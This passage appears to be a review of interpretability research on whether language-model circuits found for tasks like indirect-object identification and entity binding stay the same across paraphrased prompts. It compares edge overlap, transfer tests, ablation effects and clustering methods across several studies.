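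That is possible because the baseline is lenient. Each half contained fewer than 100 pairs of prompts, and the two halves contained different sentences. The original and reworded prompts presumably used the same full set of available sentences. The smaller samples and the different sentences would both make the halves look less alike, so rewording the instruction probably has a somewhat larger effect than the means suggest.

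Renaming the labels changed the circuits more, but the version with new labels also rephrased the question, so the labels may not explain the whole drop in overlap. Even with new labels, the circuits used many of the same parts of the model, and the overlap in attention heads and MLPs was at least 0.5 in every row.

### Templates whose circuits fall into separate groups

Wu and colleagues found much larger differences. They cite an earlier version of the paper by Méloux and colleagues as showing that paraphrases can lead to dramatically different circuits, which is hard to reconcile with an average overlap of 0.80. But the evidence from Wu and colleagues doesn't depend on that claim.

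For each task, the researchers took 1,000 prompts from a range of templates, used CEAP to find a circuit for each prompt, and compared the circuits pair by pair. On subject–verb agreement, the circuits in GPT-2 small formed two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost no shared edges between them. The researchers report that circuits also depended on the template for IOI and greater-than, and in Pythia-160M.

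Most of their agreement templates aren't paraphrases of one another, though. In "The teachers the parent", the next verb should agree with "parent", the last word. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", it should agree with "senators", six words back. A linguist would call both subject–verb agreement, but only the second requires attention heads to move information about the noun to the final position, because in the first the noun is already there. If the two groups follow this distinction, as seems likely, it isn't surprising that they share so few edges.

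Franco and colleagues compared IOI wordings that are much closer to paraphrases. They used 15 wordings in both name orders, with 100 prompts for each combination, and traced a circuit for every prompt that the model got right. The comparison has a built-in baseline, because the circuits group by wording only if prompts with the same wording and different names have more similar circuits than prompts with different wordings.

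Their method, ACC++, needs no corrupted prompts. It starts with the components that directly raise the correct name's score and works backwards to find why each attention head attended where it did. For each head, it splits the output of every earlier component into the separate directions that the head's attention can respond to. It then removes the most influential pieces one by one until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the head to attend there, and the method repeats the process for the heads that produced them. The average IOI circuit has about 150 edges each in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and 215 in Gemma-2 2B.

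Circuits grouped by name order in GPT-2 small and by wording in Pythia-160M, but they did not group cleanly by either in Gemma-2 2B. Gemma's ABBA and BABA circuits tended to separate somewhat, but several groups mixed both name orders and wordings. A test set that varies only the name order would therefore separate the main groups in GPT-2 small but miss most of the variation in Pythia.

Franco and colleagues also found that, in GPT-2 small, one of the name mover heads from the original circuit works in both name orders but responds to different signals in each. In BABA prompts, the correct name is the second of the two, and four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. That mark doesn't help in ABBA prompts, where the correct name comes first, so the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure.

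These descriptions of the signals are less certain than the grouping, because a language model wrote them from one representative prompt per name order. The two prompts also differ in wording. One begins "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house" and the other begins "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden". This may not matter much, since wording produced no clear groups in GPT-2 small.

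In Pythia, changing "were working at the [PLACE]" to "were commuting to the [PLACE]" was enough to alter the circuit. The new wording adds another "to" to a prompt that already ends in "to". In the circuit for that wording, an attention head that helps to detect the repeated name also responds to the repeated "to". Franco and colleagues think this helps the model identify which "to" introduces the recipient. A person checking paraphrases for meaning would have no reason to reject "commuting to", so it makes sense to have a script count repeated function words as well as repeated names.

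### Whether a task has one complete circuit

Wu and colleagues conclude from their results that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. People can word a task in an unlimited number of ways, and if different templates use different circuits, no finite set of prompts will reveal all of them. If so, someone who changes a model's behaviour by editing a known circuit can't be sure what will happen on a template they haven't tried.

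The argument only works if new templates keep leading to new circuits. An unlimited number of templates could still share a handful of circuits, and the agreement results suggest they do, since 15 sentence structures, each in a singular and a plural version, produced two main groups. A researcher could test this by adding templates a few at a time and counting the groups. If the count levels off, a complete account of the task would have to describe several circuits instead of one. If it keeps rising, the pessimistic conclusion looks much stronger. The warning about editing circuits is harder to dismiss, because even with only a few circuits, someone still has to work out which one an unfamiliar template will use.

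Wu and colleagues consider the objection that "task" is a human category, and that a model need not handle every version of a task the same way. They reply that people can solve all versions of a task like IOI with one procedure, so a single circuit ought to be possible, and a model that uses several is wasting capacity. This argument is plausible for IOI but less so for their agreement task, where some of the variety in circuits probably reflects real differences between the sentences.

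Wu and colleagues also tested a possible remedy, asking whether training a model with most of its weights fixed at zero forces it to use one circuit for all templates. An earlier study had trained small models this way, which gave smaller circuits. They tried two Python tasks, closing a string with the matching type of quotation mark and choosing what should follow "else" or "elif". Each circuit contained about 5.2% of the model's edges.

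Making the models sparser increased the overlap between templates. As the number of non-zero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, the average overlap rose from 0.31 to 0.34 on quotation marks and from 0.36 to 0.45 on "else" and "elif". But the overlap between circuits for the two tasks also rose, so the sparser models may have been using the same few components for everything.

The comparison with ordinary models gives even less sign that this kind of training leads a model to merge its circuits. The ordinary and sparse models that were closest in overall performance had overlaps of 0.37 and 0.31 respectively on quotation marks, and both had 0.39 on the other task.

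Wu and colleagues suggest instead defining a task as the set of prompts on which the model uses the same circuit. Researchers would then know which prompts they can safely average over. But this would also make "this circuit explains the task" true by definition, so researchers would still need to specify in ordinary terms which prompts the task includes in any claim they publish.

### Why the studies disagree

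The amount of rewording explains part of the disagreement. Changing an instruction in a grading prompt leaves most of the text unchanged, renaming the labels changes more of it, and the agreement templates change which word the model needs. The overlap between circuits falls in roughly that order. In Rai and colleagues' experiments, circuits for different versions of one task had average overlaps between 0.30 and 0.66, in the middle of the range.

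Averaging over a batch can also hide differences between the circuits for single prompts. Suppose GPT-2 small uses one set of edges for ABBA prompts and a partly different set for BABA prompts. Large batches with equal numbers of each will produce similar average scores, whatever the names and verbs are, so their circuits will overlap strongly even though the circuits for single prompts split into two groups. An average overlap of 0.89 for paraphrased IOI prompts in GPT-2 small is therefore compatible with the split by name order that Franco and colleagues found in the same model.

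Circuits found on a single prompt are noisier, however. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues measured how much each edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. The standard deviation was often about half the mean with exact ablation, and often larger than the mean with EAP's estimates. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts reduces it to a tenth of the mean. Low overlap between two single-prompt circuits is therefore weak evidence that wording affects the circuit, unless circuits from prompts with the same template overlap much more, as they did in the agreement experiment.

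The size of the circuits affects the overlap even when nothing else changes. Two random circuits with $k$ edges each, from a model with $N$ edges, have an expected overlap of about

$$\frac{k}{2N-k}$$

In GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, the overlap expected by chance between two circuits is 0.0003 if each has 20 edges and 0.10 if each has 6,000, the size that Wu and colleagues used for IOI. Real circuits can also agree more as they get larger. When the labels were renamed on the sentence-similarity task, the overlap for Qwen was 0.18 at 50 edges, 0.32 at 100 and 0.42 at 200.

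Overlap also understates the agreement between circuits of unequal size. A circuit of 50 edges that lies entirely inside one of 100 has an overlap of only 0.50. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), a study of training that concentrates a behaviour in a smaller circuit, therefore also reports containment, the share of the smaller circuit's edges that are also in the larger one. For IOI circuits from runs with different random seeds, the median overlap was 0.53 but the median containment was 0.93, so most of the apparent disagreement was a difference in size.

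The discovery method can matter more than the wording. For the instruction-tuned Llama model on greater-than, Méloux and colleagues changed both the type of ablation and the way EAP-IG combines scores across prompts. One version returned 28 edges and the other 10, with three in common, an overlap of 0.09. Feldhus and colleagues compared their method with ACDC on the inference task in Qwen. For circuits of 200 edges, the overlap was 0.03, though they used only ten pairs of prompts. Rewording the instruction on the same task gave an overlap of 0.75.

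In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices at once for IOI in GPT-2 small, including the scoring method, the ablation, the corrupted prompts and the wording. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit, and the median overlap between pairs of these circuits was 0.04. Mahale then reduced each circuit to a short description, such as "early layers, distributed". Two circuits chosen at random had different descriptions 73% of the time. Fixing the prompt version reduced this to 72%, and fixing the evaluation metric reduced it to 59%.

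The experiment used only two versions of the prompts, so it could easily have understated the effect of wording. The circuits also ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, which makes a low median overlap almost inevitable. Still, overlaps from papers that used different methods can't measure how much wording matters. A better test would use one method to score every edge on each of the 3,000 IOI prompts, then compare circuits from single prompts and from scores averaged over prompts at several fixed sizes.

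### What overlap cannot show

Two circuits can overlap heavily even when neither reproduces the full model's predictions well. On subject–verb agreement in the base Llama model, circuits from new datasets had an average overlap of 0.80, but their predictions differed from the full model's on 77% of prompts.

The index also counts every edge equally. When Méloux and colleagues varied all their settings together on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, they obtained 330 circuits that used 464 different edges between them. Only seven of those edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. If these seven account for most of the circuits' effect, the circuits are more alike than their overlap suggests. Reporting each edge's frequency and measured effect would help show whether most of the circuits share the same important edges.

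High overlap can also hide differences, since two circuits could contain exactly the same edges and use them differently. The name mover head in GPT-2 small belongs to the circuit for both name orders, but it responds to different signals in each. Franco and colleagues found that their groups became clearer when they compared edges instead of components, and clearer again when they also compared the directions that carry the signals.

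Low overlap also doesn't mean that two circuits do different jobs. In their experiments with rare and common words, Bayat Makou and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much two circuits overlapped and how well one worked on the other's prompts. In Wu and colleagues' example, the circuits for the two agreement prompts about senators and teachers have an overlap of only 0.13. On the senators prompt, the full model gives the correct verb forms 0.35 more probability than the wrong ones, and the circuit from the teachers prompt still gives them 0.26 more. On the teachers prompt, the full model gives the correct forms 0.12 more, but the circuit from the senators prompt gives them 0.22 less. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't show that only one of the circuits works on the other's prompt.

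## Testing one circuit on other versions of the task

A transfer test runs a circuit found on one version of a task, unchanged, on prompts from another version. It shows whether the circuit still behaves like the full model when the prompt changes. Edge overlap can't show this, because two circuits might share most of their edges and one could still fail on the other's prompts if it lacks a single edge.

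### How the test works

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, transfer only the circuit's list of edges from one task to the other. The clean and corrupted prompts both come from the new task. Edges on the list carry activations from the clean prompt, and all other edges carry activations from the corrupted one.

The score is ordinary faithfulness with a borrowed circuit. If $C_i$ is the circuit found on version $i$ and $m_j$ is the average logit difference on prompts from version $j$, the normalised formula becomes

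$$f_{i \to j} = \frac{m_j(C_i) - m_j(\varnothing)}{m_j(G) - m_j(\varnothing)}$$

The natural comparison is $f_{j \to j}$, the score of the native circuit, which is the one found on version $j$. Swapping $i$ and $j$ gives a different test and can give a different result.

Kisako and colleagues ran the test on ten language and arithmetic tasks in five models. The circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" overlapped more than most pairs and did well and badly on similar sets of tasks. Asking the model to spell out the same expression instead of calculating it gave a different circuit, so the operation mattered more than the notation. They also found that overlap did not always match transfer, perhaps because a few shared edges account for much of a circuit's effect. Like Bayat Makou and colleagues, they warn against treating low overlap as proof of separate mechanisms.

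Some ways of reporting transfer make it look better than it is. Kisako and colleagues divide many of their scores by the native circuit's score, so a borrowed circuit with a faithfulness of 0.3 gets 0.75 if the native circuit scores only 0.4. They also publish the undivided scores, which readers need to spot such cases. Circuit size can also make transfer look better. When they replaced fixed-size circuits with the smallest ones that reached 0.85 on their own task, transfer scores fell, especially for the circuits that spell out expressions. Those tasks probably need few edges, and the spare edges in the fixed-size circuits had been helping with other tasks.

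Most automated methods define an edge as connecting two components at every token position, so the list of edges can be applied to a sentence of any length. The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues described also specifies token positions. Its duplicate token heads, for example, belong to the circuit only at the second "John". Before running the circuit on a new kind of sentence, a researcher has to decide which word plays the same role.

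### When the correct name is repeated too

The three-step IOI algorithm drops every repeated name and outputs the one that is left, so it has no answer if both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues used this to design difficult prompts, in which a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" comes just before the one where John gives something away. These are the full model's results:

| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the correct name | Wrong name scores higher |
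|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |

The last row is a control. Adding a sentence that repeats the giver's name does not increase errors, so the errors come from repeating Mary's name. This supports the claim that GPT-2 small relies on detecting repetition. But the model was wrong less than a quarter of the time, and it would be wrong about half the time if it could only detect repetition, because it would have to guess between the names.

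An informal test from August 2026 put the second "Mary" inside a place name. It compared prompts like "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to" with copies that had "Cedar Park" instead, in 128 matched pairs built from 8 templates and 16 pairs of names. The model preferred the correct name in 95.4% of the Cedar Park prompts and 94.5% of the Mary Park prompts, a difference of about one prompt. Using "Mary Park" lowered the logit difference by 0.23 on average, a tenth of the drop that Wang and colleagues measured.

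The model did detect the repetition. At the "Mary" in "Mary Park", the duplicate token heads put more than half of their attention on the first "Mary". The S-inhibition heads, which normally pass on the information about repetition, still attended mostly to the second "John". So detecting a repeated name isn't enough to lower its score much. The test replaced no activations, so it can't show why the S-inhibition heads favoured "John". It also doesn't show whether the repeated "Mary" did little harm because it named a park or because of where it stood in the sentence.

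### A circuit that does better than the model

Wang and colleagues ran only the full model on their difficult prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit as well. Their DoubleIO prompts mention the correct name a second time, by adding words such as "Mary was happy" after the trip to the store. TripleIO prompts add another sentence, "Mary sat on a bench." They used 200 prompts of each kind and divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's:

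| Prompts | Circuit | Model | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.119 | 3.484 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2.722 | 2.118 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 3.174 | 1.227 | 2.586 |

The model becomes less certain with each extra "Mary", while the circuit hardly changes. On TripleIO, the model's odds in favour of Mary over John are about 3 to 1 and the circuit's are about 24 to 1. Nainani and colleagues had expected the circuit to choose John there, because Mary is now the most repeated name. (As Wang and colleagues wrote it, the algorithm still gives no answer, since it drops every repeated name.)

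The circuit does so well because of how researchers test it. In the full model, a DoubleIO prompt activates the duplicate-detecting heads at both the second "Mary" and the second "John". At the end of the prompt, the S-inhibition heads can then pick up both signals. One signal lowers John's score, which helps, and the other lowers Mary's, which hurts.

The published circuit includes the route into these heads only from the second "John", because ordinary IOI prompts have no second "Mary". During the test, mean ablation therefore removes the signal that Mary's name is repeated and leaves only the signal about John. The S-inhibition heads then steer the name movers away from John, and the name movers copy "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after their label S2 for the second mention of the subject.

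They traced the effect by comparing how strongly each head attended to the token that leads to the right answer and to the token that leads to the wrong one. In the full model, duplicate token head 3.0 (head 0 in layer 3) divides its attention about equally between the two, but in the isolated circuit it clearly favours the one that leads to the right answer. Induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 and S-inhibition head 8.6 change in the same way. At the end of the prompt, head 8.6 gives the two repeated names about equal attention in the full model, but in the circuit it gives the second "John" more than twice as much as the second "Mary".

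The ablation leaves some heads unchanged. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 already strongly favour the second "John" in the full model, which may be why GPT-2 small usually gets DoubleIO right without the ablation.

On DoubleIO prompts, the person running the test has to mark one of the two repeated names as the subject, and therefore as the wrong answer. This choice of position gives the circuit the answer. Ordinary IOI prompts don't have this problem, because only one name is repeated. A researcher could check this by keeping the route from the second "Mary" and ablating the one from the second "John". If the circuit then confidently chose John, that would confirm that the answer comes from the experimenter's choice of route.

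### Does the circuit generalise?

Nainani and colleagues next looked for circuits that match the model on the new prompts. They started from the original circuit, which has 110 edges by their count, and restored routes from other words. For DoubleIO, the best addition was the route from the second "Mary" to the three duplicate token heads and two previous token heads, which added ten edges. For TripleIO, they added another ten edges for the third "Mary". The edge overlap with the original circuit is therefore 92% (110/120) for DoubleIO and 85% (110/130) for TripleIO.

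They conclude that the circuit "generalizes surprisingly well". The overlap figures are weak support for this, because a search that starts from the old circuit and only adds edges can't return a very different one. A second experiment gives good evidence that GPT-2 small reuses the same heads. They measured the effect of every attention head on the new prompts from scratch, and the same name movers and S-inhibition heads had the largest effects, along with the heads that feed them.

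A circuit is supposed to match the model, including its uncertainty and mistakes, so a faithfulness of 2.586 isn't evidence that the original circuit explains the new behaviour. That score is further from 1 than the 0 that a circuit with no preference would get. The added edges correct most of this error on TripleIO, where faithfulness falls to about 0.79. On DoubleIO, they reverse the error but shrink it only slightly, from 0.60 above the model's logit difference to 0.50 below it.

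Nainani and colleagues also found that both the model and the DoubleIO circuit do better when the correct name comes first in the sentence. They attribute this to head 2.2, a previous token head that attends mostly to whichever name appears first. The three-step algorithm also leaves out the order of the names.

### Algorithm, circuit or ablation

When a circuit behaves differently from the model on new prompts, the problem may be the description of what the circuit does, the choice of edges, or the ablation.

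The description is the easiest to test because its predictions can be checked against the full model without ablation. The three-step algorithm fails this test on DoubleIO, where it gives no answer but the model usually gives the right one. Wang and colleagues may still have chosen the right heads, since the same heads could follow a better algorithm, such as one in which repetition lowers a name's score by an amount that depends on where the repetition occurs.

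If adding edges brings the circuit closer to the model, as adding the routes from the extra "Marys" does on TripleIO, the original choice of edges was at fault. To look for a fault in the ablation, a researcher can keep the edges and prompts fixed and change only the replacement activations. If the score then changes a lot, it depends on the replacement activations as well as the circuit.

Nobody seems to have published that comparison for S2 Hacking, but an experiment by Rai and colleagues comes close. One of their IOI versions is much like DoubleIO, with "Mary was talking on the phone" added to the prompt. The corrupted prompt changes only the second "John". Attention in GPT-2 small uses only the current and earlier positions, so the activations before that word are identical in both prompts. These include the signal that "Mary" is repeated, so ablation can't remove that signal where it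 arises. On these prompts, a circuit found on ordinary IOI had a faithfulness of 0.61, with no sign of the inflated scores that Nainani and colleagues saw.

We can't attribute the whole difference in results to the ablation, because Rai and colleagues also found their circuit with EAP-IG, included MLPs and didn't restrict edges to particular positions. Their ablation can't show whether the circuit includes the edges that produce the signal about Mary, because that signal survives whichever edges are in the circuit. Using both kinds of corrupted prompt would address this problem and the one with the other study's ablation.

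### Thirty-two versions of four tasks

Rai and colleagues built 32 versions of four tasks to see how often circuits transfer. The tasks were IOI, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, where the model has to remember which thing is in which box. For example, if the prompt puts a key in box D and a rose in box C, "Box D contains the" should be continued with "key". They used GPT-2 small and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges.

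They only compared versions that differed in a single respect, such as the number of names or the position of the box in the question. This gave 137 pairs across the three models. They dropped one pair because the scores for Qwen's coloured-box circuit were unstable. The full model and the empty circuit scored almost the same on that version, so the formula divided by nearly zero, and a circuit borrowed from another version scored 2.49.

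For each direction in the other 136 pairs, they calculated how far the borrowed circuit fell short of the native one on the same test prompts:

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f_{j \to j} - f_{i \to j}$$

Some shortfall could arise by chance, because each test set has only 200 prompts. Each version therefore has a noise floor, estimated by drawing two bootstrap samples from its test set 2,000 times and scoring the native circuit on both. The floor is the 95th percentile of the differences between the paired scores. A transfer fails only if the shortfall is greater than the larger of the two versions' floors. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points, and the floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9.

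| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer in both directions, but counting each direction separately, 172 of the 272 transfers succeeded and 100 failed. Sampling noise in the test sets alone would be expected to cause about seven failures, so most of the 100 reflect real differences between circuits. The totals are weak evidence about tasks in general because three-quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, where the eight possible positions of the box in the question alone supply 28 pairs per model.

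The noise floor is calculated by resampling the test prompts with the circuit held fixed, so it leaves out chance variation in the circuit itself. A new set of discovery prompts would have given a somewhat different circuit. Rai and colleagues found that circuits from separate halves of the same version had an edge overlap of only 0.58. Running each of those circuits on the other half's test prompts would show how large a shortfall can be when the version hasn't changed.

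Overlap was a poor predictor of transfer. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. Low overlap was a weak sign that a pair would transfer neither way, but overlap didn't distinguish two-way pairs from one-way pairs.

### What counts as success

A circuit can fail to transfer by this standard even if it works well on the other version of the task. All the addition circuits in Llama scored at least 0.90 on every version they were tested on, and no shortfall was larger than about 0.03. Two of the five pairs still count as one-way, because the noise floors for addition are so low that even small shortfalls can exceed them.

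A circuit can also pass with a low score. In GPT-2 small, the ordinary IOI circuit scores 0.61 on the prompts with an extra sentence about Mary, so it misses about two-fifths of the model's behaviour. It still passes because the native circuit scores only 0.56.

A more serious problem is that the test catches scores that are too low but not those that are too high. A circuit with the score of 2.586 that Nainani and colleagues measured on TripleIO would pass easily. Among the actual results, a Qwen circuit found on prompts with eight boxes scores 1.98 on prompts with two, and it passes because the native circuit scores 1.11. Measuring each score's distance from 1 would catch such cases.

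### The pairs that fail both ways

Rai and colleagues treat failure in both directions as their strongest evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for two versions of a task. There are seven such pairs, with these shortfalls in percentage points:

| Model | Versions | Larger shortfall | Smaller shortfall | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI, names and letters | 27.0 | 12.7 | 4.0 |
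| Llama | IOI, names and letters | 14.2 | 10.1 | 3.2 |
| Qwen | IOI, names and letters | 26.9 | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Llama | IOI, three names and extra sentence | 24.2 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Llama | Entity binding, first and eighth box | 39.0 | 18.1 | 12.2 |
| Qwen | Entity binding, third and eighth box | 53.8 | 12.1 | 5.8 |
| Qwen | Entity binding, fourth and eighth box | 30.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The change from names to letters is the only one that fails both ways in all three models. It replaces the two names with "Person X" and "Person Y", so the prompt ends in "Person X gave a drink to Person" and the answer is "Y". This is a large change because the prompt now ends in "Person" instead of "to", and "Person" has already appeared three times, each time followed by a letter. The model could use that pattern to predict that a letter comes next. The new final word alone would disqualify the change as a paraphrase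 under Zhang and colleagues' rules for rewrites.

The passive version also changes more than the wording. In "John was given a drink by", the missing name is the giver's, so the answer is no longer an indirect object, although it is still the name that occurs once. The IOI results are therefore better evidence about how far the task can be stretched than about ordinary paraphrases. In three of the seven pairs, the smaller shortfall is also within about two points of the noise floor, so a slightly different circuit might have put those pairs in the one-way group.

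### What one-way transfer can mean

Rai and colleagues offer two explanations for the 86 one-way pairs. The mechanism for one version may include everything needed for the other, or the two mechanisms may be distinct but partly overlap. A third possibility is that the discovery method found a better circuit on one version than on the other.

Name order in Llama looks like an example of the third. The circuit found on ABBA prompts scores 0.85 on both ABBA and BABA prompts. It still fails the test on BABA because the native circuit, found on BABA prompts, scores 0.99 there. The BABA circuit also scores 1.01 on ABBA prompts, so the pair counts as one-way.

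Rai and colleagues used three methods to search GPT-2 small for IOI circuits. Plain EAP produced circuits too weak to interpret, but EAP-IG and direct ablation of each edge produced usable ones.

| Circuit found on | EAP-IG, tested on ABBA | EAP-IG, tested on BABA | Direct ablation, tested on ABBA | Direct ablation, tested on BABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| BABA | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

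The ABBA circuit found with EAP-IG is mediocre on both orders. It falls short of the BABA circuit on BABA prompts mostly because the BABA circuit does better on its own order than the ABBA circuit does on ABBA. With direct ablation, the ABBA circuit works well on ABBA prompts but loses 0.33 on BABA prompts, while the BABA circuit works on both. This looks like a real asymmetry, and it would fit Franco and colleagues' finding that a name mover head uses a signal in BABA prompts that doesn't help in ABBA prompts. A circuit found only on ABBA prompts might leave out the edges that carry this signal.

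The pooled IOI test set in GPT-2 small is unlikely to reveal this asymmetry. It is supposed to combine the two orders, but every EAP-IG circuit's pooled score is within 0.03 of its score on BABA prompts alone. The BABA prompts seem to dominate the average, so a circuit can do badly on ABBA prompts without lowering its pooled score much. For example, the circuit found on the pooled prompts scores 0.73 on the pooled test set, 0.76 on BABA and 0.40 on ABBA.

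The appendix by Rai and colleagues gives enough detail to separate the explanations, because readers can compare each transferred circuit's score with both its score on its own prompts and the native circuit's score. The Llama ABBA circuit scores 0.14 below the native circuit but no lower than on its own prompts. For entity binding in Qwen, the circuit found on questions about the first of eight boxes scores 0.80 on its own prompts and 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where the native circuit scores 0.93. Both differences are large, so this circuit does stop working when the question moves to the end of the list. The circuit for the eighth box scores 1.22 on questions about the first. It passes, but its score is about as far above the model's as the native circuit's 0.80 is below it.

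## Finding a circuit from a mixed set of wordings

Researchers can put new wordings into the discovery set instead of testing a finished circuit on them. They hope the search will then find a circuit for the task itself, not for one phrasing of it. Whether this works depends on how the search combines the wordings. Most automated methods average the edge scores over all the prompts.

### What averaging does to the scores

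Here are some invented scores for seven edges on two wordings of a task, with equal numbers of prompts in each wording:

| Edge | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.30 |
| F | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| G | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

A search for a two-edge circuit returns A and B, the edges that both wordings use. A search for six edges returns A to F, which are all the edges in the two mechanisms. A search for four edges returns A, B, C and E, so each wording is missing an edge it needs.

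The six-edge circuit alone doesn't show whether the model uses all six edges on every prompt or a different four on each wording. Faithfulness is high in both cases. In the second case, the circuit still includes the four edges that wording 1 needs (A, B, C and D), and adding E and F makes no difference. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher has to remove edges. If removing C and D ruins the circuit's performance on wording 1 but has no effect on wording 2, the circuit contains two mechanisms.

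The proportions of the wordings also affect which edges are kept. If only 10% of the prompts use wording 2, the average for F drops to 0.05, and G replaces it in the six-edge circuit even though G has little effect on either wording. Positive and negative scores can also cancel out. In an even mix, an edge that scores 0.6 on one wording and −0.6 on the other averages zero, so the search may drop it despite its large effect on every prompt.

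### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues mixed whole tasks to test how a circuit search handles mixed mechanisms. In one experiment, they combined 300 addition prompts, such as "10 + 50 =", with 300 entity-binding prompts about things in boxes. They used EAP-IG to find a single circuit with 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B, and compared it with circuits of the same size found on 600 prompts from one task.

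| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does well on both addition and entity binding, although each single-task circuit fails on the other task. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit's scores could easily conclude that Llama uses one mechanism for both.

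Of the edges in the mixed circuit, however, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Rai and colleagues take this as evidence that the mixed circuit combines parts of two mechanisms rather than forming a new one that serves both tasks. The 2% adds little to that argument, because averaging scores across tasks makes a low figure likely. An edge that missed the cutoff on both tasks would need fairly high scores on each to enter the mixed circuit. Each single-task circuit's failure on the other task is better evidence.

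The percentages also show that quite different sets of edges can be faithful on the same task. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges (28% plus 15%). It still scores 0.92 on addition, so most of the addition circuit's edges were apparently unnecessary, at least when the entity-binding edges replaced them.

The rise from 0.60 to 0.70 on entity binding is odd, because the mixed set had half as many entity-binding prompts. It might be chance, since the noise floors for this task in Llama are around 9 to 13 percentage points. But mixing entity binding with IOI or with repeated sequences also raised the score, to 0.75 and 0.79. The circuit found on entity binding alone probably misses some useful edges that the other tasks happen to add.

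Across ten combinations of model and task pair, every mixed EAP-IG circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks. The mixture doesn't have to be even. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on 40% IOI prompts and 60% repeated sequences did as well on IOI as a circuit found on IOI alone, and one found on 30% IOI prompts did 88% as well.

However, a mixed circuit does not always perform both tasks. When plain EAP replaced EAP-IG, the circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, even though it contained 73% of the edges in the circuit EAP found for entity binding alone. Counting the edges a mixed circuit shares with each task's circuit therefore can't show which tasks it will perform.

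Two wordings of one task usually have more in common than addition and entity binding do, so these results show what can happen in a search, but not how often paraphrases cause it. The closest case with wordings is name order in GPT-2 small. When Rai and colleagues pooled ABBA and BABA prompts and scored edges by direct ablation, the circuit scored 0.95 on BABA prompts but only 0.57 on ABBA prompts, where the circuits found from either order alone had scored much higher. BABA prompts dominated the pooled data, but that can't fully explain the low score, because the circuit found from BABA prompts alone also did well on ABBA prompts. A circuit found from mixed wordings needs a separate score for each wording, because a good average can hide a low score on one of them.

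### Grouping the prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups first and then finding one circuit per group with whatever discovery method the researcher already uses. Their version of the sorting step works as follows:

1. Score every edge separately on every prompt.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs, and mark every edge as in or out.
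3. Compress these long lists of marks to 20 numbers per prompt with principal component analysis, which preserves as much of the variation between prompts as it can.
4. Use a clustering algorithm, k-means, to put prompts with similar numbers in the same group.

The algorithm's input doesn't include which task or version a prompt belongs to. It separated mixtures of whole tasks perfectly in all three models. In GPT-2 small, for example, it sorted IOI prompts and repeated sequences into seven clusters, none of which contained both. Circuits from the sequence clusters scored close to zero on almost all IOI prompts, and vice versa. When the researchers split the same prompts at random into groups of the same sizes, every circuit worked moderately well on prompts from both tasks.

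Versions of a single task are harder to separate. The method did best on the seven pairs whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. It put the two versions into different clusters in all seven pairs. The clusters' circuits clearly worked on different versions in four pairs, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. Random splits produced a visible boundary in two of the seven. On the other 129 pairs, circuits from clusters were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random splits.

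The researchers also helped the algorithm by setting the number of clusters to the true number of versions. The automatic rule they used for mixtures of tasks typically returned about ten clusters when there were only two or three versions. Someone who has 105 paraphrased templates and doesn't know how many mechanisms they involve couldn't supply the true number.

A clean split doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, either. In Llama, the clusters perfectly separated sums of two numbers from sums of three, yet the circuit for each kind of sum scored at least 0.90 on the other. The edge scores differed enough to sort the prompts but not enough to affect what the circuits could do. This resembles the "phantom specialization" that Bayat Makou and colleagues found with rare and common words.

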